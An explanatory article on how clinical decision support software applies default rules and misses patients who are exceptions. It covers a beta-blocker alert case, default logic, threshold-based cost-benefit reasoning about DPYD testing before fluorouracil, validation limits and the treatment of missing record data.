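# Rare exceptions to default rules in clinical decision support

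## Default rules and the patients they do not fit

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information, warnings or recommendations about a specific patient, such as a test to order, a drug to start or a dose to lower. It does this by comparing the patient's record with medical knowledge or with patterns from earlier patients. Much of its advice rests on default rules, which are recommendations that the system applies unless it has information against them. Developers write these rules because they suit most patients. An exception is a patient who meets a rule's conditions but for whom its recommendation is wrong, and for a few of these patients the usual treatment can be fatal.

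Megan Prictor, a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, describes such a death in *Who is at fault when medical software gets it wrong?*, published in August 2022 in Pursuit, the university's online magazine. A patient is about to go home after a heart attack. A pop-up alert in the hospital's software recommends a drug because the patient is supposedly not yet taking it, and the doctor prescribes it. A few days later the patient dies with twice the recommended amount of the drug in the body. The patient had already been taking the drug in a tablet that combined it with another. The record listed that tablet, but the software did not recognise that it belonged to the same category as the new prescription. The doctor knew the two should not be combined but had relied on the alert.

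In *Where does responsibility lie?*, the law-journal article behind the magazine piece, Prictor (2022) says the death is hypothetical and explains that she varied a real American case report to suit a legal analysis. Stone (2017) reported the case in *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system*, and Wright, Wright and colleagues (2018) retell it in *Smashing the strict hierarchy*. Doctors had started a heart attack patient on carvedilol, which blocks both alpha and beta receptors. Beta blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure. At discharge, the resident received an alert that the patient was not on a beta blocker and ought to be. The resident accepted the suggestion and added atenolol, a second beta blocker. The patient developed symptoms from a slow heartbeat and low blood pressure and returned to the emergency department. Wright and colleagues mention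 no death. The Melbourne story is therefore based on one real case, with a changed ending. The combined tablet is also a change, because carvedilol is a single substance with two effects.

The software failed when it looked up the drug's class. Stone traces the error to ignorance of how an outside pharmacy system categorised its data. In Prictor's version, the outside database has one group for alpha blockers, one for beta blockers and one for drugs that are both, and drugs in the combined group appear in neither of the others. The engineer who writes the alert assumes that they appear in all three, so a search for "any beta blocker" misses a patient who takes a combined drug every day.

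Wright and colleagues found the same fault in a records vendor's documentation template and in an outpatient alert that kept firing for patients already on carvedilol or labetalol, a similar drug. They found no sign that the alert had led to anyone receiving two beta blockers, though many clinicians had typed complaints that "the patient is on carvedilol" before anyone fixed it. The common cause was a strict hierarchy, which allows each drug only one parent class. Of the drugs in use at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital network, 24% belonged to more than one class in a US Food and Drug Administration system that permits several. In SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, the share was 39%, which Wright and colleagues think may be too high because SNOMED sometimes lists a drug under both its function and its chemical family. Building alerts on standard drug classes is recommended practice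 because it makes rules easier to maintain as new drugs enter a class, so the developers were not obviously careless.

A drug's route into the body can cause similar trouble. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, some with false alerts and some with missing ones. A common cause was a drug list that included forms that do not act on the whole body. For instance, beta blocker eye drops could make a heart patient look treated when the heart is getting no useful dose.

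### From the record to the patient

CDS comes in three main kinds, each with its default in a different place. In the oldest kind, people write the rules by hand. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* describes one such system for warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose needs frequent adjustment. The system has 210 messages: 133 about interactions with newly started drugs, 70 about the warfarin dose, 5 of general guidance and 2 about bleeding. Anyone with access to the rules can read what they cover and, with more effort, notice what they leave out. Most of the errors found in internal tests were misplaced parentheses and connectors, and spelling mistakes, which a missing rule would not produce.

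Predictive models estimate a probability from data on past patients and prompt action when it crosses a threshold. The system in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* is designed to raise an active alert when, for example, the calibrated probability of a complication exceeds a cut-off chosen by the hospital unit. Models of this kind also check prescriptions. The scoping review *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity* includes a 2019 Israeli study of machine-learning alerts for possible prescribing errors, alongside older systems that run on clinical rules. A predictive model's default comes from whatever was typical of the patients in its training data, not from a rule that someone wrote.

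A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and generates answers in ordinary language. A clinician can type in a question, and the hospital can supply parts of the patient's record with it. The default is roughly the treatment most often linked to such a patient in the training text, and there is no list of conditions to inspect.

For a recommendation of any kind, a rule or model first turns facts from the record into a proposal. Some systems then check whether they have adequate grounds for giving advice, and take a default action if they do not. A clinician accepts or rejects the proposal, and later monitoring may show that it was wrong. Prictor stresses that CDS is meant to support decisions, not to dictate them or carry them out. However, some devices, such as automated insulin pumps, adjust treatment themselves, so no clinician checks the dose at the time it is given.

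An alert is a message that the system shows when a rule or model flags a risk. Alerts vary in force. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* grades decision support on five levels, from none to "restricted", where the prescriber cannot proceed. An override is a clinician's decision to proceed against an alert or recommendation. In Stone's case, the patient needed an override because the alert's advice was harmful.

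Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a case on a hospital ward. A nurse fetching Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, noticed that the dispensing cabinet's screen did not match the medication record, but assumed the screen was right. The patient received diltiazem, a heart drug, and by the next morning had a slow heartbeat and markedly low blood pressure. The correct information was available to the nurse, as it was in the record of Stone's patient.

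### The logic of a default

Logicians worked out the form of such rules well before hospitals had much software to put them in. Raymond Reiter published his logic for default reasoning in 1980. In the notation that the University of Groningen's *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* sets out, a default has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. Cardiff University course notes put the inference in words: if A is deducible, and it is consistent to assume B, then conclude C. A rule for penicillin could read:

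Infection(x) : ¬Allergy(x) / GivePenicillin(x)

The sign ¬ means "not". The prerequisite is that patient x has an infection that penicillin treats. The justification is that x has no penicillin allergy. The consequent is the prescription.

The system tests the prerequisite and the justification differently. It must derive the infection from its facts, but it only has to check that "no allergy" is consistent with its conclusions, which is the same as failing to derive "allergy". Suppose the facts about a patient called Ann contain only her infection. The default applies, and the system recommends penicillin. If the fact Allergy(Ann) is added, the default no longer applies and the system withdraws the recommendation. In ordinary deductive logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion. Default logic is called "non-monotonic" because it allows this, which makes it useful for rules with exceptions.

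The consistency check is also where an unrecognised exception enters, because it compares the justification only with the stored facts and rules. If Ann is severely allergic to penicillin but nobody has entered the allergy, the system runs the same computation and reaches the same result for her as for a patient who tolerates the drug. Defaults can also express the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever is not recorded as false, as Antoniou points out in a tutorial on the subject.

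A complete record does not close the gap. The alert in Stone's case has the form

HeartAttack(x) : ¬OnBetaBlocker(x) / StartBetaBlocker(x)

and the stored facts did include carvedilol. What the system lacked was the sentence "whoever takes carvedilol is on a beta blocker". Without that sentence it could not derive OnBetaBlocker for this patient, so the justification stayed consistent and the default applied. The reasoning was valid at every step.

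Developers can make the rule stricter by moving a condition from the justification to the prerequisite. Prescribing penicillin would then require a record that someone had asked about allergies and the patient had none. An empty field would block the prescription instead of letting it through. This would delay treatment for every patient with an empty field, though nearly all of them could have taken the drug safely. Antoniou observes that people sometimes adopt a default because the opposite decision could lead to disaster, even if the default is not the most probable conclusion. His example is the presumption of innocence.

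Defaults can also conflict. In a stock example from the Cardiff notes, Quakers tend to be pacifists, Republicans tend not to be, and Richard Nixon was both. A patient who has had a heart attack and also has severe asthma presents a similar conflict, because the heart attack is a reason to give a beta blocker and the asthma is a reason not to. Given two such defaults, Reiter's logic produces two internally consistent sets of conclusions and no basis for choosing between them. Someone has to specify which default takes priority, which is possible only for combinations that have been anticipated.

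### Why nobody can finish the list

No one can list all the conditions under which a rule fails, a difficulty that John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named the qualification problem. His draft *A bird can fly* (1982) answers Marvin Minsky, who had argued that logic was unsuited to common sense because the rule that birds can fly has exceptions for ostriches, dead birds and anything else a person might think of. McCarthy defended his own technique, circumscription, which in effect assumes that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. One can then write "birds fly unless abnormal" and leave the list of exceptions open. This improves how the rule is written, but it does not tell the system which birds are abnormal. Similarly, a medical rule ending in "unless contraindicated" does not tell the system which patients should not have the treatment.

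Fox and Thomson (2003) argue in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* that developers can automatically check a medical knowledge base for internal consistency, and partly for gaps, but cannot prove it clinically complete, because it can only try to capture current professional and scientific opinion. Even a high-quality system that works exactly as intended may give bad advice in atypical circumstances, such as an unusual combination of conditions, so developers need to do more than repair malfunctions.

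*How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes a guideline-based prescription checker that, by the end of development, passed all 202 clinical cases and 2,392 test cases it was tested on. These results showed that the software handled the situations its developers had planned for. The developers then laid out most of the knowledge bases as decision trees, with one path for each patient profile, and by reading through the trees they found errors that the tests had missed.

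The other project, *Designing an automated clinical decision support system to match clinical practice guidelines*, dealt with opioids for chronic pain. Testing found mostly technical errors, but also clinical cases that none of the experts had anticipated. Because the guideline covered non-cancer pain, the developers had at first excluded every patient with a cancer diagnosis. The people who wrote the guideline objected that some patients with cancer also have chronic pain from another source, and that the system would give them no advice.

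### Unrecorded, unencoded and unknown exceptions

An exception can go unrecognised for three different reasons, and it matters which, because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

An exception is unrecorded when the system has a rule for it but the patient's record lacks the fact that would trigger that rule. For example, a woman tells the ambulance crew that penicillin once closed her throat, but nobody enters this in her hospital record. Adding rules would not help her, because the system already has the right one. To obtain the missing fact, the hospital could ask her about allergies before the first dose, import records from other providers, or set the system to treat an empty allergy field as unknown.

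An exception is unencoded when clinicians know about it but the system has no rule or variable for it. JAMA Performance Improvement (2018) reviewed such a case in a podcast. A hospital had built guideline-based care into an order set, a ready-made bundle of orders, but did not update it when the guideline changed, and a heart attack patient received contraindicated beta blockers. Stone's patient is another example. The relevant fact was on record and pharmacists know what carvedilol does, but the software did not link the two. Fuller records would not have helped in either case.

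Expert review, prompt updates to the rules, and tests using patients the rules may not fit can help. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, has a tool that tests a hospital's ordering system with orders that should trigger a warning. Wright and colleagues suggest testing with drugs that have several effects, drugs that have several ingredients, and drugs whose effect depends on the route. A clinician who knows the exception and is still checking the recommendations can also override them.

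An unknown exception is one that nobody had identified when the system was built. When abacavir, an HIV drug, came on the market in the late 1990s, a small share of patients had a severe reaction to it, which could kill them if they stopped the drug and then took it again. Doctors knew of the reaction but could not tell beforehand who would have it. No rule could have picked these patients out, so there was none for a reviewer to miss, and questioning the patients would not have identified them. Two safeguards are still possible in principle. The system can detect that a patient is unlike those it was built for and withhold its advice, but this works only if the difference shows in the data, and a patient with an unmeasured gene variant looks ordinary. Monitoring after treatment starts can limit the harm to the patient and, once enough cases accumulate, reveal the pattern behind them.

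Researchers did find a pattern with abacavir. In 2002 they linked the reaction to a gene variant, HLA-B*57:01, and from then on a prescribing system without a rule for the variant had an unencoded exception. Once a hospital adds the rule, a carrier who has never had the genetic test is an unrecorded exception. The patient's biology is the same throughout, but the remedy changes from doing research to updating the software to ordering a blood test before the first dose.

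## Weighing a rare death against a rule that is usually right

A blood test before the first dose takes time and money for every patient but changes treatment for only a few. A hospital therefore needs to decide when a rare exception justifies checking everyone. Fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, and capecitabine, a tablet that the body converts into fluorouracil, are a good example because researchers have measured most of the quantities involved. More than two million people a year receive drugs in this family, according to *DPYD genetic polymorphisms in non-European patients with severe fluoropyrimidine-related toxicity*. By default, patients receive a standard dose scaled to their body surface area.

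The enzyme dihydropyrimidine dehydrogenase (DPD) breaks down more than 80% of that dose. Only 1% to 5% acts on the tumour, according to *Dihydropyrimidine Dehydrogenase Deficiency Testing for Patients Treated With 5-Fluorouracil and Capecitabine* (Canada's Drug Agency, 2025). In a patient with too little DPD, the drug accumulates, and an ordinary dose can cause severe diarrhoea, inflame the lining of the mouth and gut, and leave the patient with almost no white blood cells. The deficiency usually comes from variants in the DPYD gene.

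*Consensus of experts from the Spanish Pharmacogenetics and Pharmacogenomics Society* estimates that 3% to 8% of Caucasian people have a partial deficiency and 0.01% to 0.5% a complete one. *Near Miss or Standard of Care?* estimates that about 1 in 1,000 people have a complete or near-complete deficiency, usually without symptoms until they take the drug. As with the patients at risk from abacavir, the decision support system can identify these people only after the hospital has added a rule for the deficiency and tested them for it.

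### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of patients for whom the advice is correct. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a complete deficiency, software that recommends the standard dose to everyone is right about that deficiency 99.9% of the time, but it recommends a potentially fatal dose to every patient who has it. Accuracy gives all errors equal weight, even though wrongly suspecting a deficiency may delay treatment by a week and missing one may kill the patient.

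A useful check can even lower accuracy. Suppose that 0.5% of patients are exceptions. The check flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Normal patients | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 543 | 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 flagged patients are exceptions, a positive predictive value of about 8%. This is the base-rate problem. Normal patients outnumber exceptions by 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5% of them produces far more flags than correctly flagging 90% of the exceptions. Accuracy falls from 99.5% without the check to about 95% with it. A hospital that judged by accuracy would switch the check off, and all 50 exceptions would then receive the harmful default instead of 5.

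Whether the check is worth having depends on what happens to the 498 normal patients. If a flag leads to a call to the pharmacist, the burden is small. If it leads to weeks without chemotherapy, the false flags could do more harm than the check prevents. Clinicians who see eleven false flags for each true one may also develop alert fatigue and stop reading them.

### The threshold approach

Doctors face the same trade-off when they diagnose disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) starts from the doctor's estimate of the probability that a patient has a particular disease. The doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test first and use the result to decide whether to treat.

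Without a test, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has the disease with probability p. Treatment brings a benefit B if the patient has the disease and a harm R if not, so the expected benefit is p·B and the expected harm is (1 − p)·R. The two are equal when p = R/(B + R), and the doctor should treat when p is above that threshold. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, so the right decision can be to treat a patient who probably does not have the disease.

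When a test is available, there are two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because the disease is too unlikely to justify the test's risks and costs. Above the test-treatment threshold, the disease is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing. The test is useful only between the two, where its result can change the decision. A National Academies text gives the example of an exercise test that puts the probability of disease at 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 76% would treat after either result, so the test wouldn't change the decision.

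The method carries over to a default rule if "disease" becomes "being an exception" and "treatment" becomes "departing from the default". Let p be the share of exceptions among the patients the rule covers, and H the harm that the default does to one of them. The check has sensitivity s, false-positive rate f (1 minus the specificity) and cost c per patient. Let d be the harm of withholding or delaying the default for a normal patient. Applying the default to everyone then has an expected harm per patient of

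p·H

and checking first has an expected harm of

p·(1 − s)·H + (1 − p)·f·d + c.

The first term is the harm to exceptions that the check misses, and the second is the harm to normal patients whom it wrongly flags. Checking is better when the second total is smaller than the first. Subtracting p·(1 − s)·H from both sides gives the condition:

p·s·H > c + (1 − p)·f·d

The left side is the harm the check prevents, assuming that flagging an exception prevents all of that harm. The right side is the combined loss from checking everyone and from acting on false flags. Every quantity has to be in the same unit, such as deaths, years of life or money.

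Rearranging the condition gives the lowest share of exceptions at which the check pays for itself:

p > (c + f·d)/(s·H + f·d)

This example uses the check with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and assigns a harm of 1 to a false flag and a burden of 0.1 to running the check once. If the default is 10 times as harmful to an exception as a false flag is to a normal patient, the check is worthwhile only when exceptions make up at least 1.7% of patients. That threshold falls to 0.17% if the default is 100 times as harmful, and to about 1 in 6,000 if it is 1,000 times as harmful. If 0.5% of patients are exceptions, the check is therefore worthwhile in the second and third cases but not in the first, even though its positive predictive value is 8% in all three.

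Using a single value each for s and f is a simplification. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that many tests give a number instead of a yes or no, and that the best cut-off for that number shifts with the probability of disease. Treating the cut-off as fixed makes such a test look less valuable than it is, so using the threshold model leads to too little testing. The objection applies to detecting DPD deficiency by measuring the blood concentration of uracil, which DPD also breaks down. It matters less for a genetic test for particular variants.

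### The numbers for fluorouracil

The exceptions here are carriers of the four DPYD variants that laboratories most often look for. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Pharmacogenetics of DPYD and treatment-related mortality on fluoropyrimidine chemotherapy for cancer patients*, pooled 36 studies with 16,005 patients. Of these, 587 carried a variant, so p is 3.7%. Thirteen of the carriers, or 2.2%, died of the drug's toxicity. *Fatal 5-Fluorouracil Toxicity With Hyperammonemic Encephalopathy, Lactic Acidosis, and Pneumatosis Intestinalis* (Matar, Sembroski and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar meta-analysis with 14 deaths among 13,363 patients with no identified variant, or 0.1%. The standard dose therefore causes about 2.1 extra deaths per 100 carriers, which is H measured in deaths.

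Suppose that the laboratory finds every carrier of the four variants and that an adjusted dose removes the whole extra risk, so that s is 1. Then

p·s·H = 0.037 × 1 × 0.021 ≈ 0.0008,

or about 8 deaths avoided per 10,000 patients tested. That is one death for roughly every 1,300 tests.

The estimate could be too low or too high. All 36 studies tested for the *2A variant, but only 7 tested for one of the other variants and only 9 for another, so the true share of carriers is probably higher. Shears's *U-M research and outreach inform FDA action aimed at protecting cancer patients* puts that share at about 7%, of whom 2% to 3% die on standard treatment. At those rates, 14 to 21 carriers would die per 10,000 patients. The Canadian review cites 13 deaths among only 322 carriers in 13 studies, which would put a carrier's risk at 4%. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same number of deaths among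 more carriers, so the review's figure probably leaves out studies in which nobody died, which makes the drug look more dangerous than it is.

The first item on the other side of the inequality is the price of the test. Canadian provinces reported prices of CA$50 to CA$500 per test. At one death avoided per 1,300 tests, that is CA$65,000 to CA$650,000 per death avoided, before subtracting any savings on hospital care. An Ontario Health analysis, which the agency summarises, estimated a 91% probability that testing everyone is cost-effective at CA$50,000 per year of life in full health.

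Waiting for the result is also part of c, because every tested patient may have to wait. Results in Canada took 5 to 10 days, or 24 to 48 hours in an emergency. If the wait raised the average patient's risk of dying by more than 0.08 percentage points, it would cause more deaths than the 8 per 10,000 that testing avoids. For many patients, the laboratory can run the test while the hospital plans the chemotherapy, so testing doesn't delay treatment. For a patient whose tumour is advancing fast, starting treatment at once can be the better choice by the same calculation.

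False positives matter less here. If the laboratory wrongly reported a variant in 1% of non-carriers, about 96 patients in 10,000 would receive too little of the drug. These errors would outweigh the benefit only if underdosing raised each of these patients' risk of death by at least 8 percentage points.

Undertreatment of true carriers is the more serious worry, and Nova Scotia cited it as a barrier to testing. Almost 98 in 100 carriers survive the standard dose, and a lower dose might treat some of their cancers less effectively. Any resulting deaths must be subtracted from H. If lower doses led to two extra cancer deaths per 100 carriers, testing would save no lives overall. A pooled analysis of three studies in the Canadian review found no significant difference in tumour response between carriers on adjusted doses and other patients on standard ones. That is reassuring, but three studies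 are too few to rule out a loss as small as two in 100.

#### How well testing works

*Implementation and clinical benefit of DPYD genotyping in a Danish cancer population* compared 230 patients genotyped before treatment with 492 earlier patients genotyped afterwards from stored samples. Severe toxicity was slightly more common in the group tested before treatment, at 27% against 24%. Among carriers, however, 19% of the earlier group were hospitalized for toxicity and 4.8% (2 of 42) died, compared with no hospitalizations or deaths among the 22 carriers tested before treatment. Carriers were too small a part of each group for this improvement to show in the overall rate. With so few carriers, the difference in deaths could easily be due to chance.

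Carriers can still have severe toxicity on an adjusted dose. In *Real‐world study on fluoropyrimidine‐related toxicity outcomes in cancer patients*, 27% of carriers on adjusted doses had severe toxicity, compared with 21% of non-carriers, though the difference could be due to chance. Among carriers of *2A, the figure was 44%.

The test performs far worse at predicting severe toxicity from any cause. Across nine studies, its median sensitivity was 8.1%, with a specificity of 98.6% and a positive predictive value of 61.1%, according to Canada's Drug Agency. Matar and colleagues give a higher sensitivity of 20% to 30% for the standard four-variant panel. Both estimates mean the test misses most cases, partly because age, kidney function, dose and untested variants can also lead to severe toxicity. Deaths are more concentrated among carriers. The two meta-analyses record 13 deaths among carriers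 and 14 in the far larger group with no identified variant, so testing would have flagged roughly half of the patients who died. A hospital that entered 8% as s and the harm of a death as H would undervalue the test, because 8% is its sensitivity for severe toxicity rather than for death.

Sensitivity also varies between populations. Most studies looked for the four variants most common in people of European ancestry, but *DPYD genotyping in patients receiving capecitabine* reports more than 450 variants that researchers have linked to toxicity. A value of s measured in Denmark may be too high for patients of African or East Asian descent, in which case their doctors would trust a negative result more than they should.

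### Testing advice in Europe and the United States

European regulators acted first. France made DPD testing mandatory in 2019, with most tests measuring uracil. In April 2020 the European Medicines Agency recommended testing before treatment, by either method, and the UK, Germany, Switzerland and Belgium then gave similar advice.

American advice remained divided for longer. According to a presentation by the Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC, 2023), the European Society for Medical Oncology advised testing; the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, advised against it; and the American Society of Clinical Oncology made no comment. Petitioners had asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require a test in a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label, as it does for HLA-B*57:01 with abacavir. In January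 2025 the FDA only advised clinicians to "consider testing".

On 3 October 2025 the FDA adopted a stronger label for capecitabine, and the NCCN's colon cancer guideline of 30 October now also recommends testing for DPYD variants (Nelson and Shaaban, 2025). Under the FDA's *Safety labeling update for capecitabine and fluorouracil (5-FU)*, clinicians should test for these variants before starting either drug "unless immediate treatment is necessary". They should avoid both drugs in patients whose variants cause complete deficiency, and choose an individual dose for those with partial deficiency. The exemption for urgent treatment fits the formula because urgency makes c large.

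Even with the label, no FDA-authorised test is available yet, and the existing tests differ in the variants they identify (Oncology Nursing News, 2026). OncLive's *FDA Underscores Risks Associated With DPD Deficiency*, which covers the FDA's February 2026 announcement, reports that some specialists still find universal testing controversial. Their reasons include the lack of standard tests, the loose match between a patient's genes and enzyme activity, and the rarity of severe deficiency.

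The new advice changes the default for decision support software. A system that follows it should request a test result before recommending a standard dose, and should not treat the lack of a recorded variant as clearance to give that dose.

### Why validation misses rare harm

Hospitals and developers usually gain confidence in a rule by applying it to past or test patients and counting the failures. A rare failure may well not occur among those patients, so a count of zero is weaker evidence that the rule is safe than it seems.

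Suppose a rule harms a fraction q of patients. The probability that n randomly chosen patients all escape harm is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q still reasonably compatible with no harm is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for small q gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If no harm occurs in n patients, the 95% upper bound on the true harm rate is therefore about 3/n.

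The guideline-based prescription checker, for example, passed all 202 of its clinical cases. Even if those cases had been a random sample of patients, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, which is 15 times the frequency of complete DPD deficiency. They were not a random sample, so even that upper limit does not apply. To show that a rule causes death in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, a developer would need to apply it to about 30,000 patients with no deaths from it.

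The Danish result on deaths has the same weakness. With no deaths among 22 carriers, the upper bound on the death rate is 3/22, or about 14%, well above the 4.8% in the earlier group. This study alone is therefore not enough to show that adjusted doses save lives.

A validation sample may contain no exceptions. If 1 patient in 1,000 has a complete deficiency, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes no one with it. The results would then be the same whether or not the software handled the deficiency correctly. An individual doctor's experience is also a small sample. *Near Miss or Standard of Care?* suggests that the average clinician might see one such case in a career and attribute the death to chance. Larger trials before release would put a tighter limit on the possible death rate, but few could be large enough to detect a death that occurs in 1 patient in 10,000.

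### When nobody knows how common the exception is

All of these calculations need a value for p. Researchers can supply one for DPD deficiency because they know which patients to count. For an unencoded exception, the medical literature may contain the figure, but the developers have no reason to look it up if they have not thought of the exception. For an unknown exception, there is no figure to find. Doctors used fluorouracil for about two decades before severe toxicity from DPD deficiency was first reported in 1985. During that time nobody could have entered p, or s, since there was no test to consider.

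There may be more such exceptions with the same drug. Matar and colleagues describe a 56-year-old man with tonsil cancer who began vomiting within 24 hours of starting a fluorouracil infusion. His doctors had taken a blood sample for DPYD testing on the day treatment began. They stopped the infusion and gave an antidote about 24 hours later. His blood chemistry improved, but then his white cell count collapsed, part of his bowel appeared to be dying, and he died after his family chose comfort care. The test result arrived three weeks later and was negative for all 12 variants on the panel. An earlier result would have classed him as a normal metaboliser and supported the standard dose. His sensitivity remains unexplained, and one case is not enough to estimate how many others share it.

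One response is worst-case reasoning, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is attractive here because it needs no probabilities. But almost any drug can kill some patient, so a hospital that looked only at the worst outcome of giving a drug would give very few. For a cancer patient, the method may not favor either option, because the worst outcome of withholding fluorouracil is also death.

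Precaution is a less extreme approach that recommends protective measures against a serious and plausible harm before the evidence is complete. The European advice of 2020 was somewhat precautionary, since there were hardly any randomised trials of DPD testing. The weakness of precaution is that protective measures carry their own risks. Doctors can lower the dose as a precaution against toxicity or give the full dose as a precaution against the cancer. Choosing between these requires some idea of how likely each harm is, and that information was missing.

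Expected value, the method behind the formula, weighs both harms, but without data somebody has to guess p. A developer who leaves an exception out of the model has in effect guessed zero, and at zero no check is worth doing. A guess that is too high can justify almost any check, because even a tiny invented probability multiplied by the harm of a death gives a large expected harm.

The reverse calculation, which finds how common exceptions must be for a check to be worthwhile, is easier to defend. It works best for a check that does not depend on knowing the cause, such as a phone call on the second day of treatment to ask about vomiting and diarrhoea. The call would have reached the man with tonsil cancer after his symptoms began, though stopping the drug early did not save him. If, as above, the call had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and applying the default to an exception did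 1,000 times as much harm as falsely flagging a normal patient, the call would be worth making if more than 1 patient in 6,000 were an exception of any kind. To justify skipping the call because exceptions are rarer than that, a hospital would need about 18,000 patients in a row without one.

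## How records and rules treat missing information as normal

The calculations so far assume that a check has the facts it needs about each patient. Hospital records have many gaps, though, and the software must still produce a result. It usually follows the closed-world assumption and treats a danger that nobody recorded as absent. The patient then receives the default, and nothing on the screen shows that a fact was missing.

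### Allergies, drug lists, tests and examinations

An empty allergy field can mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles and found that poor allergy records were a recurring problem. In one general hospital, staff had filled in 114 of 117 allergy boxes only partially and left the other three blank. On one oncology ward, 82.4% of drug charts had an allergy entry, but only 68.8% of those entries matched the medical notes, so just 57% of all charts had an entry that matched.

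An allergy can also be recorded in a form that the rule cannot use. If a nurse types "throat swelled after penicillin" as free text, a rule that searches for a coded allergy will miss it unless the software can interpret ordinary language, which few systems did at the time of the review. A rule can also miss an allergy that is recorded in a separate computer system. In *Implementation of medication alert systems and pharmacist satisfaction*, Omoto, Inagaki and colleagues (2026) surveyed 41 hospitals in Japan's Iwate Prefecture. Some pharmacists complained that allergies in the patient record did not carry over to the pharmacy's system, which lacked them until someone entered them again by hand.

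One remedy is to make the admitting doctor enter something about allergies for every patient, even if it is "no allergies". Légat and colleagues cite this advice, and also a comparison of five medical vocabularies in which only SNOMED CT had a separate code for not knowing whether a patient has allergies. But when the field is compulsory, a doctor in a hurry may enter "no allergies" just to move on, replacing missing information with a false statement.

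An incomplete drug list is harder to spot than an empty allergy field. A list of five drugs looks complete even if the patient takes a sixth that another clinic prescribed. The software compares a new prescription with only those five, so it can report no interaction even when the new drug interacts with the sixth. Pharmacists in the Iwate survey complained that their systems did not check new prescriptions against patients' own medicines for dangerous combinations or duplicates.

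A laboratory value is usually missing because nobody ordered the test. A rule that lowers a dose when creatinine (a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail) is high leaves the dose unchanged for a patient with no creatinine result. Missing results are common even in intensive care. *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* (Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues, 2026) examined 148,532 intensive care stays in American hospitals. On the first day, 19.6% of stays had no usable result for creatinine and 64% had none for bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails.

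Some note templates pre-fill the examination with normal findings, such as "abdomen soft", which stay in the note unless the clinician changes them. If a clinician signs the note without examining the abdomen, the record contains a normal finding that nobody made instead of a blank. The stricter default rule described earlier, which requires a recorded normal finding before treatment, does not protect against this because the template has already supplied the finding.

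Researchers do something similar, though openly, with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for an unresponsive patient to 15 for a fully alert one. Staff cannot assess a sedated patient properly. Lambden, Laterre and colleagues (2019), in *The SOFA score*, propose that clinical trials use the last score from before the breathing tube went in or, if there is none, 15 for as long as the sedation lasts. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues instead gave patients with a missing score a 7 if they were on a ventilator and a 15 if not. A sedated, ventilated patient whom nobody had assessed beforehand would count as fully alert under the first convention and as deeply unresponsive under the second. In the main analysis by Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues, 25.4% of the patients with a filled-in score died in intensive care, compared with 16.8% of those with a recorded one. Most of the patients with a filled-in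 score were on ventilators, and 15 would have been a poor guess for them.

### How an unmeasured organ scores zero

Clinicians use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to rate six systems: lungs, brain, circulation, kidneys, liver and blood clotting. Each system receives 0 points if it works normally and up to 4 if it is failing, so the total runs from 0 to 24. Many researchers give an unmeasured system 0 points, the same as a normal one.

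For example, a woman with previously healthy organs might enter intensive care with pneumonia. Nobody orders a bilirubin test, and the laboratory cannot count her platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, because the sample has clotted. The thresholds below are the ones Lambden and colleagues give for the original score.

| Component | Her actual value | Correct points | Points she receives |
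|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs: blood oxygen pressure divided by the inhaled oxygen fraction | 350 mmHg | 1 | 1 |
| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Circulation: mean arterial pressure | 78 mmHg | 0 | 0 |
| Kidneys: creatinine | 1.0 mg/dL | 0 | 0 |
| Liver: bilirubin | 2.4 mg/dL (not measured) | 2 | 0 |
| Clotting: platelets | 95,000 per microlitre (not measured) | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 1 |

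Doctors define sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, partly by a rise of at least 2 points in this score. With 5 points she meets the criterion and with 1 she does not, so a sepsis alert that used the lower score would not fire. Assuming that an organ is normal can make the total too low but never too high, because zero is the lowest possible score for a component.

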